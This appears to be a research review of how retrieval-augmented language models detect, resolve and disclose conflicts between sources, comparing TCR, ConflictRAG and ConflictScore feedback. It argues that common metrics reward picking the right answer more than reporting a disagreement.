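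| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: answers only | Llama-3.1-8B: with reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B: answers only | Qwen2.5-7B: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing when, and only when, it should (F1) | 79.6 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| Claims supported by a cited document | 71.8 | 85.7 | 68.3 | 83.8 |
| Response suits the type of conflict | 72.1 | 79.5 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| Adopts the right answer | 69.6 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

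The reasoning helped most with refusals and citations. The comparison is imperfect because the models trained with reasoning also saw a few dozen extra examples and practiced the individual stages separately. These models were more accurate, but their outputs were about ten times as long.

The gains in suitable responses, 7.4 and 3.6 points, matter most for disclosure but are also the least certain. The automatic judges agreed with people at only 0.41 on these ratings. On misinformation, the figure was 0.15, although two people agreed with each other at 0.73. The team therefore relies on the direction of the effect. Responses suited the type of conflict better after training in 11 of 12 comparisons with untrained models.

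This training encourages disclosure, because the example answers present both sides of a dispute, mark outdated information and correct false claims. But the measure in the table's last row gives no credit for mentioning the right answer as one of several possibilities. A developer who chose a model by that measure alone would favor one that resolves conflicts over one that reports them.

Combining the measures into one number can give refusals too much weight. In one of the team's combined scores, a model that refused at exactly the right times but never gave a usable answer would still get 0.4 out of 1, because questions that require a refusal make up 40% of the score but only 17% of the test. The team sensibly focuses on the separate measures instead.

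### Methods that mainly reward the right answer

Two systems from 2026 detect conflicts before or while a model writes its answer. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) describes one of them, TCR, which handles conflicts between a document and the model's own knowledge. TCR calculates how closely the document matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how likely the model is to know the answer itself. A small trained component feeds these three numbers to the model.

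TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting alone. On questions with one Google result as context, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 54.8% with TCR and 51.2% with the best competing method. It is unclear whether TCR makes misleading documents override the model less often, which is one of the paper's main claims. The abstract reports a drop of 29.3 points, but in the results the corresponding figure for Llama-3-8B rises from 19.5 to 61.9, in a column where lower is supposed to be better.

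Ye and colleagues call their system transparent because a developer can inspect the three numbers. For example, when the model gave its own ability to answer a rating above 0.7, it switched to the document's answer about 4% of the time, compared with 42% when the rating was below 0.3. But the user doesn't see any of this information, and the tests measure whether the answer is correct and faithful, not whether it mentions the conflict.

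ConflictRAG, published by Wang and colleagues in May, compares the retrieved documents in pairs. For a factual conflict, it ranks the sources by criteria such as authority and date, and for a conflict of opinion it presents every view. The model then writes an answer with notes about the conflicts. Its share of correct answers was 5.3 to 6.1 points higher than that of the best competing method, though the team estimates that the judge's bias toward annotated answers may account for up to 2.5 of those points.

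The system adds notes that disclose conflicts, but they barely affect correctness, its main measure. When the team removed the notes, correctness fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, while the transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. The team's combined score covers correctness, detection, resolution and faithfulness to the sources, but not transparency. A developer who tuned the system for either correctness or the combined score could drop the notes with little effect on that score.

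ConflictScore can also provide feedback to models. Liu and colleagues had four models answer two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using ten Google results. The models then saw which claims ConflictScore had flagged as conflicted and answered again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, more than it did with a general instruction to watch for contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers to questions with conflicts, and changed five of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

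One of the spoiled answers shows the risk of this feedback. The model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then switched to the wrong answer because several pages described chewing it as illegal too. The feedback had pointed out the conflict without indicating which pages were reliable or whether they had copied one another. The models could only choose A or B, so the test rewarded the right choice and gave them no way to disclose the conflict.

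A developer who wants a model to disclose conflicts should reward disclosure separately from correctness. The reward could require the answer to name the sources and give each one's position accurately, so that a vague hedge or an invented explanation would not qualify. Training should also include many questions on which the sources agree, with a penalty for inventing a conflict, because otherwise the model may learn to report a disagreement every time.
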